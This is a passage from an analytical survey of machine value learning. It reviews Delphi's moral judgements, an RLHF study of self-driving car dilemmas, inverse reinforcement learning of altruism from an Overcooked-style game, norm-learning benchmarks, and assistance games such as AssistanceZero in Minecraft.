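Jiang and colleagues used a test similar to the fact-swapping test that the philosopher Joshua May recommends. They wrote 259 situations that add circumstances to simple acts. Delphi judged 88.7 per cent of them correctly, and GPT-3 at most 75.4 per cent. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but matched the size of the shift only 74.5 per cent of the time. The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity. A model trained on a random 1 per cent of the Norm Bank reached 89.7 per cent accuracy, while one trained on seven times as many examples, all of them acts without circumstances, reached 87.1 per cent.

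Some of Delphi's other answers make this look less like a grasp of reasons.

| Act | Delphi's verdict | Changed version | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | Wrong | To save a child | Okay |
| Ignoring a friend's phone call | Rude | After a fight with the friend | Okay |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | At 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | If others don't see it | Okay |
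| Performing genocide | Wrong | If it creates jobs | Okay |

Saying that the act was secret did not change Delphi's verdict on the cat, but rewording the secrecy did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi sometimes reverses a correct verdict when the query includes an innocuous phrase usually associated with good acts, such as "creates jobs". Delphi also handles numbers poorly. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion.

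*Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025) offers a general explanation. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, so they treat situations described in similar words as similar. But moral language depends on pragmatics, meaning what people are doing with words in a given setting, and two acts can break the same norm even when their descriptions share no words. In Social Chemistry, for example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both labelled as subverting authority.

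To test this, Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to identify the kind of moral concern behind a situation, and increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000. Accuracy on new Social Chemistry situations did not improve, but on a comparison task, telling positive from negative sentiment, it rose to almost 100 per cent. They conclude that a model handles a new moral case well only if it has trained on a similar one.

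The flat result could also have a more mundane cause. It is far from obvious that the birthday party is about authority, and if annotators assign such categories loosely, more of their labels won't help any learner. Annotators can agree more easily on plain verdicts, and Delphi did improve as it got more of them. Still, the earlier explanation fits Delphi's mistakes well, since a model that had understood why genocide is wrong would not be swayed by the jobs.

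Jiang and colleagues tried to supply the missing reasons by hand. Their hybrid version breaks a query such as "mass genocide for greater good" into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill". It then drops as few verdicts as it can to remove contradictions and takes a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on difficult queries from the public and fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank. The hybrid also records which rule or part produced the verdict. However, the rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert rather than from the labels.

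### Description or prescription

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, oppose training models to make moral judgements at all, and argue that such a model would be unsafe at any accuracy. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral. Its labels also come from text with almost no context, and Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. In the Norm Bank's format, the question Ines faces might become "telling a friend his novel is bad", which omits the pact and the resignation.

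Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi turns a description into a prescription. A dataset can record what some Americans thought in a given year, but a system that answers "it's wrong" tells its user what not to do. They add that averaging guesses works for the weight of an ox, which has a true answer, but averaging moral judgements makes the majority right by definition. In parts of Europe most people may hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce the prejudice. People settle moral questions by arguing about them, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible, and the paper calls the result "populism without democracy".

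In a revised version of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, like the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them, and that it should not give people moral advice. They also deny that contradictory judgements are a bad starting point. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that moral theory start from people's considered judgements, including those that conflict, and then adjust judgements and principles to each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

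The comparison with a survey is weak. A survey's results include who was asked and how many of them disagreed, and Delphi's answers leave out both. A model that answered "about seven in ten of these crowdworkers would call this rude" would avoid much of the criticism. Delphi has also been used to determine what other systems do, not just to describe moral judgements. Its makers used it to pick the most morally positive sentences for a story generator, and other researchers have used it to keep software agents from harmful acts in text games. Its judgements then play the same role as a reward model's scores when a laboratory trains a chat model.

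The reply is right about Rawls and contradictory judgements, but his method requires people to give up a judgement when it clashes with a principle they are surer of. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not do this in the way theories like his require.

A bias test by Delphi's developers shows how hard it is to separate description from prescription. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, and checked whether Delphi agreed with each of the 8,094 resulting statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or social class, and none of those about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When "have" was changed to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi's original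 answers may therefore have partly reflected the fact that poor people are often denied their rights, but a user who read them as moral verdicts could take them to mean that poor people should not have those rights.

### Two raters and a swerving car

In *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026), Mbrice, Ali and colleagues used RLHF on a single moral decision: what a self-driving car should do when braking can no longer prevent a collision. They wrote 200 such scenarios and set aside 40 for testing. They represented the car only as a list of 40 numbers, including its speed, its passengers and the pedestrians on each path. The policy chooses once per scenario whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right.

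A codebook defined the correct choice under two ethical frameworks. The utilitarian choice was whichever caused the fewest pedestrian casualties. The Kantian choice was always to keep course, on the ground that swerving into people uses them as a means. This is a crude version of Kant, since hitting a fourth person while swerving to avoid three does not use the fourth as a means of saving the others. A policy could also score perfectly on the Kantian condition while ignoring the scenario, so Mbrice and colleagues treat that condition only as a check that their training software worked.

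The preference labels came from two people recruited from a college population, neither of whom had formally studied these theories. They picked the more ethically appropriate manoeuvre in each pair they were shown. The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on their choices. The model's score made up 70 per cent of the policy's reward, and hand-written safety rules supplied the other 30 per cent.

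After two million training steps, the policy made the utilitarian choice in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, it chose what Mbrice and colleagues call self-sacrifice, which the raters had favoured, over the option with the fewest casualties. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the study's own measure of utility kept falling. Without the human feedback, agreement with the utilitarian choice peaked at 90.3 per cent. This figure cannot be a score on the 40 test scenarios, because each scenario counts for 2.5 percentage points, so it is not strictly comparable with the 42.5 per cent. It mainly shows that a policy trained on a suitable hand-written reward can learn to minimise casualties.

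Mbrice and colleagues attribute the gap to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal or greater harm done by failing to act. Someone with this bias would rather let the car hit three people than steer it into one. They interpret this inconsistently, blaming noise in the human preferences in the caption to one graph but concluding in the discussion that the car learned human ethics as people practise it.

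The labels are not necessarily faulty just because they disagree with the codebook. The raters had to say which manoeuvre was more ethical, and nobody told them to count casualties. They may have thought that passengers who bring a dangerous machine onto the road should bear its risks, a view that many people would defend on reflection. Or they may have pictured a brave driver sacrificing himself, when the car would actually be injuring a passenger who may not have volunteered. Both lines of reasoning would produce the same label. The raters were also in no danger. Mbrice and colleagues cite Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), who found that people favour utilitarian cars in the abstract but resist them when they or their families would be the passengers.

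One result does suggest a problem with the labels or the training. The policy never swerved left, although left was the utilitarian choice in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Neither heroism nor omission bias would explain a preference for right over left, unless the scenarios happened to differ in some other way between the two sides. It is at least as likely that the reward model learned too little from two people's comparisons.

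The raters probably were not utilitarians, since few people are. But two raters are too few to support a conclusion about how humans in general judge, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could easily have shown the raters some pairs twice. Answers that changed would probably have reflected noise, since convictions usually stay the same. The researchers could also have asked separately which manoeuvre would hurt fewer people. If the raters answered that correctly and still preferred the other manoeuvre, they had understood the outcomes and cared about something else. The researchers would need to talk with the raters about their reasons to find out what that was.

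### Moral judgements without labels

Labels may mostly bring out moral content that a model has already learned from text, rather than add it. The Delphi experiment provides limited evidence for this. Training on 0.1 per cent of the data, about 1,400 examples, gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, and adding the remaining 1.4 million or so raised it to 93.2 per cent.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, released in January, used no human labels for training at all. They took four openly available models that had learned only to continue text, and gave each one about 2,000 claims from the Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The model had to mark every claim true or false in the way that made the whole set hang together best. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the labels with the highest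 value of

Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions.

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The penalty rules out contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A. There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels and changes them step by step. It keeps each change that raises the total and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

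For all four models, the resulting labels matched the crowd's at least 81 per cent of the time, more often than the chat versions of the same models did when asked directly. For three of the four, training on the model's own labels worked slightly better than training on human labels. The method's error rate on the human rights statements was also lower, at 4.1 per cent against 9.9 per cent for the chat models.

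Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's lower score that models need explicit moral teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues have weakened that conclusion considerably. If a model can reconstruct most of the crowd's verdicts by making its own answers consistent with one another, it must have learned those verdicts beforehand. A few labels may then do little more than show whose judgements the user wants and in what form.

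This is still learning from people, since people wrote the text and much of it consists of them judging one another. The text may also have included the datasets behind the Norm Bank, which were public before these models appeared. Coherent judgements can still be wrong. Labels that reflect a consistent prejudice would predict one another very well, and exposing the prejudice requires outside judgements. Alizadeh and colleagues needed the crowd's labels to find out how well the method had done.

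Labels do seem to add something. Delphi reached 98 per cent on the Norm Bank's yes-or-no claims, though part of that may be familiarity with the way software had reversed the rules. Alizadeh and colleagues got their weakest results on utilitarian questions, where the smallest Llama model improved only from 52 to 60 per cent. They attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for many people. But in their sample question, which is simpler than that, the model must judge whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant when it makes a little brother giggle or when it tires him out enough to nap. This is difficult because it means comparing two good things, and a model gets little practice at that from right-or-wrong verdicts.

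### What the labels captured

There is strong evidence that models can predict what a particular population will call right or wrong in ordinary cases. They seem to learn much of this ability from text.

Labels capture trade-offs less well. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had difficulty with unlawful acts. Being in a hurry never justifies running a red light, but an emergency might, and the need to feed hungry children might justify a theft. To handle such cases, a model has to learn how serious a need must be to justify breaking a particular law, and a label of only "wrong" or "okay" contains little information about that. The swerving car did learn to weigh passengers against pedestrians, but nobody had chosen the weights.

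Delphi's responses to added facts are partial evidence that it learned reasons, but its genocide answer suggests it learned them only shallowly. Its predictions about local norms are uneven. It predicts that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but also that eating with the left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive. These are national norms, and none of the tests covered a norm that two friends had made for themselves.

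None of this work shows a model following a change in someone's values. After Delphi's public launch, Jiang and colleagues had crowdworkers correct its answers to about 78,000 queries, many about race and gender, and retrained the model. The rate of errors about human rights fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, but the data contain no record of anyone changing their mind.

No one tested practical judgement either. Whoever writes a query to Delphi has already picked out the morally important facts. The car's policy takes over only once a collision is certain, whereas a driver with good judgement would have slowed down a few seconds earlier, on seeing the children at the kerb.

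## Altruism inferred from how people play a game

The crowdworkers whose judgments trained Delphi could call an act generous without giving anything up. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) instead recorded 300 people deciding under time pressure whether to give something up to help someone. They then used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer how much two groups of players valued helping.

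### Two kitchens and a bridge

Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens, and each tries to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A soup takes three onions and earns its chef ten points. The left chef has onions close to the stove, while the right chef has to walk much further for them. The left chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but the trip leaves less time to make their own soup.

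The other chef was always a bot, though participants did not know it. In round 1, participants had the easy kitchen, and the bot showed an exclamation mark to ask for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, they had the hard kitchen. Half of them, chosen at random, played with a bot that left onions on the bridge, and the rest played with one that never did. In round 3, they went back to the easy kitchen.

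All the participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist, so the researchers expected them to share more. In round 1, Latino participants gave away 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The gap was not statistically significant in the later rounds. Participants whom the bot had helped in round 2 shared about twice as much in round 3 as in round 1, while the others shared about the same amount as before.

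Being helped for one minute therefore made about as much difference as which group people belonged to. It may have made them grateful, given them an idea of how others play, or simply taught them what the bridge was for. This effect is the closest the study comes to value change, but Oliveira and colleagues trained the learner only on round 1, so it had no data on the effect.

Altruism in the game also required little sacrifice. Participants earned two dollars however many soups they delivered, so giving away an onion lost them points but no money. The researchers say the difference between the groups might have changed if money had been at stake. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, described learning a community's moral codes. The published title uses the more modest phrase "altruistic cultural values".

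### From recorded play to a reward

IRL starts by describing each situation as a list of features. Oliveira and colleagues used 18 numbers, which cover such things as where the chef stands relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge, and whether there are onions in the pot, on the bridge or in the other chef's hands. In the simplest version of the method, the reward for a situation s is a weighted sum of its features:

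r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

A high weight on "onion on the bridge" would describe someone who likes to help. The learner does not know the weights, so it needs a model of how they affect what people do. The usual model is the formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to all kinds of human choice. Here the options are whole routes through the game, and a route's reward is the sum of the rewards for the situations along it.

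The learner then searches for the weights that make the recorded play most likely:

1. It guesses some weights and trains a policy to collect as much of the resulting reward as it can.
2. It counts how often that policy reaches each situation, and compares this with how often the human players did.
3. It raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than the policy, lowers it for those they reached less often, and starts again.

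Oliveira and colleagues cut the round 1 recordings into 2,958 short traces, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of these, or 16 per cent, the player put the onion on the bridge. As a rough calculation, suppose a learner considers only where the onion ends up and begins by valuing the bridge and the pot equally, so it predicts sharing half the time. To lower that prediction to 16 per cent, it has to set the reward for sharing ln(2,482 / 476) ≈ 1.65 below the reward for cooking.

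The actual study used a small neural network instead of the weighted sum, and trained a separate one on each group's traces. For comparison, it trained two more, one on examples of constant sharing and one on examples of no sharing.

The researchers rescaled the four learned rewards to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a sharing ratio for each, which is the average reward per step for taking an onion to the bridge divided by the average reward per step for taking it to one's own pot. The agent that always shared had the highest ratio, followed by the agent trained on Latino players, the agent trained on White players and the agent that never shared. Both groups' rewards assigned a high value to onions in the pot. The main difference was that the Latino group's reward assigned more value to an onion being on the bridge or in the other chef's hands.

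This ordering is almost guaranteed, because the search adjusts the reward until the policy behaves like the people in the recordings. Oliveira and colleagues accept that plain imitation would also have produced an agent for each group that behaved like the group's average. Inferring a reward is useful because the reward may still apply when the situation changes.

### New kitchens and a donation

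They first tested this in six new kitchen layouts, without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, about the same number in one, and more in two. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six, and both agents had fairly high ratios where sharing was easy. So the reward captured a trade-off between helping and effort, not just a fixed rate of giving. But participants had played only the original layout, so nobody knows whether they would have made the same trade-off in the others.

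The second test replaced the kitchen with a donation task. The agent started with five units of money and another agent started with two. Both lost one or two units at every step and occasionally received a salary, but the other agent's salary was much smaller. At each step, the agent could keep its money or donate one unit. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often than the one with the White group's values.

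However, the researchers mapped the onion task onto the donation task by hand, rather than the agent working out the connection itself. They replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", and kept the same reward values. Each agent received a reward of 1 for having the resource itself. When the other agent had it, the Latino-trained agent received 0.27 and the White-trained agent received 0.08. Because the Latino-trained agent gets over three times as much reward when the other agent has the resource, it will naturally tend to donate more.

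The agents also gave more when they had plenty and the other had run out, but at least part of this apparent sensitivity to need came from how the researchers defined "has the resource", not from anything the players did. They defined it as having more than nothing, so a gift to someone who already had money earned no immediate reward.

Oliveira and colleagues also did not check the result against human data. They suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that a mismatch would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. As a reason to expect problems, they cite Maasai men in East Africa, who play a standard economic game about trust differently when the experimenter describes it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a new description can change how people share the same money, how they share onions is weak evidence of how they would share money.

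### Why didn't he share?

Suppose Marco plays round 1, delivers two soups and never puts an onion on the bridge. He may be selfish, he may want to help but be too slow with the controls to have time, or he may not know what the bridge does. The learner gets the same recording in all three cases. Before the game, participants had to show that they could move around, take ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but Oliveira and colleagues do not mention a similar check for the bridge.

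Researchers have known about this ambiguity since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced IRL in 2000. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so even a complete record of a perfectly rational person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. More varied evidence removes some of it. For example, if Marco had three minutes, or someone explained the bridge to him, he would start sharing unless he was selfish.

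Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a harder problem. They divide a person into a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, where

p(R) = π.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Marco may value his own soup and plan well. He may want the opposite and plan so badly that he always does what he likes least. Or he may want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation fits everything Marco will ever do, in any kitchen, so further observation can't rule any of them out.

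The last two stories sound absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't rule them out by preferring the simplest explanation, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the perverse Marco is about as simple as the sensible one. The Marco who acts from habit is simpler than either, because the program only has to list what he does.

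The learner therefore needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and it can't get this from behaviour. Spizzirri was right that behavioural data alone cannot determine what a choice expressed. But people often interpret one another successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share the necessary assumptions. A designer could build some of these in, or collect people's judgements about which actions were mistakes. The theorem is thus a good reason to combine behavioural data with other evidence, but not to stop using it.

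Any human model a designer writes will be partly wrong, and some errors do more damage than others. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, but psychologists find that people give extra weight to the present. A learner that assumes a steady rate could conclude from Ines's repeated delays in talking to Tom that she didn't care. Skalse and Abate also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. A learner that assumes Marco knew about the bridge makes this kind of mistake. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a more accurate human model reduces the error in the inferred reward.

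A few quick questions after the game would have helped, such as whether Marco noticed the exclamation mark and what he thought it meant. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not beliefs or intentions. An assistant working beside Marco could also have shown him how the bridge worked.

It is just as unclear why the other players did share. A player might give an onion out of kindness, because the other chef's kitchen is unfairly large, or to stop the exclamation marks. The 18 features don't include the call for help or the length of the other chef's walk, so the learned reward can't represent unfairness as a reason for sharing. The reward for an onion on the bridge would be just as high if the other chef had the better kitchen.

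### Whose values are they?

In the University of Washington's account of the study, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. Co-author Andrew Meltzoff compares the method to how children pick up values, which he describes as more "caught" than "taught".

Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that children acquire racial biases in the same way, by observing adults, and warn that a system learning from a group could also pick up the group's discrimination. They propose filters on what the system learns from and on what it does. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide what the filters should block. A reward inferred from the group's conduct can't be the basis for that decision, because if the group discriminates, the reward will reflect that.

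Stereotyping is a separate danger, even when the group's average behaviour is admirable. According to Oliveira and colleagues' preprint, gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. The ethnic groups differed by 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White one about 61 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the real distributions were lopsided. A donation app that suggested larger gifts to Latino users on this basis would often be wrong about them, and many would reasonably find it insulting.

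Ethnicity may also not be the right way to divide the players. Men shared more than women, and according to the preprint, this effect was twice the size of the ethnic one. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino group and 22 per cent of the White group. The ethnic difference remained after the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the agents on groups that were not balanced by gender. The "Latino" reward therefore partly reflects the larger share of men in that group.

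San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) reports that the researchers want such systems to stay flexible and not to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes. The experiment itself grouped people by the ethnicity they declared and learned one average for each group. A system that followed the researchers' advice would treat that average as a first guess at most and drop it once it had data on a few of the person's own choices.

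### Norms that people enforce

An average is also different from a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can learn a norm by observation, defines a norm as a public division of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by visible sanctions. Nobody in the onion game reprimanded anyone, and the fact that White participants gave away fewer onions doesn't mean that their culture permits keeping them or that Latino culture forbids it.

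In the simulation, a newcomer enters a place such as a café or a clothes shop, where the other agents all have to follow a hidden rule. The 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving only by certain doors, so that a model can't rely on customs it has read about. Agents can break the rule, but a red X visible to everyone then appears on the offender. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while doing its own errands. It must then complete new errands using its final belief about the rule, without further feedback.

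The best of the seven language models tested finished the errands without breaking the rule 55.3 per cent of the time. The models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but they learned little from watching others comply or receive an X, and training hardly improved this. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to pick up local norms, because one that learns only from its own violations has to offend people before it can learn what they object to.

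Real norms are harder to learn in some ways. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists several questions about norm learning that *NormGym* sets aside, including how to detect a prohibition that nobody enforces, how to tell an individual's norms from a society's, and how to keep up as norms change. An observer who heard Ines criticise Tom's prose would struggle to tell whether her bluntness was her own habit, the custom of their circle or the result of a pact. Only a pact would give Tom grounds for complaint if she started flattering him.

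### Comparisons for meaning, behaviour for weight

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses preference labels to learn what each value means, then uses IRL to infer from a particular person's behaviour how much weight that person gives to each value. The labels are comparisons in which people judge how much better one course of action serves a value than another.

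They use comparisons for the first job because behaviour reveals too little about the options people reject. If someone always picks option a over b and c, an observer learns that a is best but not whether b is better than c. For the second job, they assume that a person adds up the values according to fixed weights. Suppose a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are

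city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4,

so the driver takes the highway, although it is worse on the value that matters more to them.

The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters, who had to balance good professional practice against saving lives no matter what, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. It recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It reproduced every route the drivers chose but sometimes got their weights wrong.

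| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Correct predictions about other pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the method infers that they care somewhat. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. This is a mild form of Ng and Russell's ambiguity. It does no harm until someone builds a fast road that wastes fuel, when the system may steer the driver away from it.

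We can learn little about Armstrong and Mindermann's problem from these results. The simulated agents chose according to fixed weights, as the method assumes, so its model of humans was correct from the start. The method also needs people to report how much better one option is than another. Ordinary preference labels don't record this, though the researchers suggest that ratings on a scale could be used instead.

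The division of labour would still suit the kitchen experiment. Raters could compare two rounds of play, or two donations, and judge which was more generous. A system could then learn from these judgments what giving onions and giving money have in common, instead of relying on a hand-written mapping. Each player's behaviour would show how many points they would give up to be generous.

A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), drops the recordings of behaviour and uses only comparisons. Each agent says which of two courses of action better serves each value, and which it prefers overall. The algorithm then groups agents with similar priorities. In a simulation of 15 firefighters with five different sets of priorities, it usually found four groups, and each group's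 priorities matched about 97 per cent of its members' preferences.

No one has yet tried this on real people making a series of decisions, but it is a better way to form groups than the one in the onion study. It would put a generous White player and a generous Latino player in the same group, and neither would have to declare an ethnicity.

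## An assistant that infers a builder's goal while helping

Oliveira and colleagues' learner had only recordings of the kitchen game, but an assistant that works beside a person can also learn from how the person responds to its help. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained such an assistant in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds and removes while helping with the building.

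### One score for two players

Formally, this is an assistance game. It has a set of states s (here, where the blocks and the players are), a set of actions h for the person and a set of actions a for the assistant. Both can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. A rule determines how each pair of actions changes the state. After every step, both players receive the same reward

R(s, h, a; θ),

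where θ stands for hidden parameters that only the person knows. In Minecraft, θ is the blueprint. A correct block placed or a wrong one removed earns a point, and a mistake costs a point, whichever player makes it. The two players try to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The person can choose actions in the light of θ. The assistant has only the history of what both players have done, plus a prior, meaning a probability for each possible θ at the start.

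*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistance games to fix two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the reward it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's aim is the person's reward from the start, though it has to learn what that reward is. Second, IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from them, but making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. A better teacher would explain the steps and point out the spare coffee, and the robot would ask what the steam button does.

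Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to someone and a paperclip 0.49. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that treats this as ordinary expert behaviour learns that staples are worth more, not how small the difference is. If it knew at the start only that the two values add up to 1, its best estimate for a staple is now 0.75, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that the two were worth about the same and made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on their own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. People in an assistance game therefore have a reason to teach, although teaching is not part of the rules.

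*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) argues for learning and acting together. RLHF separates learning the reward and acting on it into two stages, while in an assistance game a single policy does both. That policy can put off a question until the answer matters and meanwhile do whatever every likely goal requires. The Minecraft assistant can dig a foundation while it knows very little about the house, but it needs to know a lot before it adds the decorations.

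### One broken block

Suppose a wall stands four blocks high, with ten blocks in its top row. The assistant considers it equally likely that the blueprint calls for a height of three or four. Then the builder breaks one of the top blocks. According to the assistant's human model, a builder does this with probability 0.6 if the wall should be three blocks high, and with probability 0.05 if it should be four, since that would take a slip of the hand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a height of three is now

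(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92.

Removing another top block is therefore worth 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 points on average, up from zero. The assistant in the study behaved similarly. After it had built some walls too high and the player broke one block, it broke the other extra blocks itself.

The Minecraft assistant couldn't speak, but if it could, the same calculation would give the value of asking the builder about the row. Before the builder broke anything, the assistant could expect zero points from either removing the row or leaving it. Asking first would have raised that to five, because half the time the assistant would learn to remove ten wrong blocks, and half the time it would learn to leave ten correct ones alone. After the break, nine top blocks remain. Removing them without asking is worth about 7.6 points on average, and asking first is worth about 8.3.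 Asking now adds only 0.7 points, so if interrupting the builder would lose more than that, the assistant should remove the blocks without asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF gives a chat model little reason to ask clarifying questions, because raters usually compare single replies and a question only helps later in the conversation. Assistance games can reward asking. *Observation interference in partially observable assistance games* cites work by Woodward and colleagues (2020), in which neural networks trained on an assistance game invented ways to seek information and answer questions.

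### Four predictions and a search

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at the Minecraft task. Early in training, most of the blocks that an assistant places are wrong, so the algorithm learned to place hardly any. Even with an extra reward for correct blocks, the best version of the algorithm built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that it had to learn the goal and how to act on it at the same time, from a very noisy score.

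They separated the two by adapting AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. One output of AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves, and the other estimates how well the game will go from the current position. AlphaZero can work out where each chess move leads from the rules, but in Minecraft the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a blueprint that the assistant can't see. *AssistanceZero* therefore adds two outputs, which predict the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house.

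To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures:

1. It picks an assistant action that did well in earlier simulations, or one that the network favours but the search has hardly tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It scores both actions against the predicted blueprint. A plank with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points.
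4. It carries on from the resulting state until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of the points still to come.
5. It adds this result to the averages for all the actions that led there.

After many rounds of this, the program favours the actions the search chose most often. Training then adjusts the four outputs to match the search's choices, the points the players scored, the person's actual actions and the true blueprint. The trained assistant did just as well with the search switched off, so the network had learned what the search found.

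### Sixteen builders

When working with a simulated person, the assistant cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179, and the pair finished slightly more of the house. The assistant built 26 per cent of the house itself. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human expert helper, built 3 per cent and saved the simulated person only four actions.

Sixteen real people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the *AssistanceZero* assistant, and with a human expert, in varying orders. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the *AssistanceZero* assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the *AssistanceZero* assistant than alone, and were impressed that it removed several wrong blocks after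 they had removed one or two.

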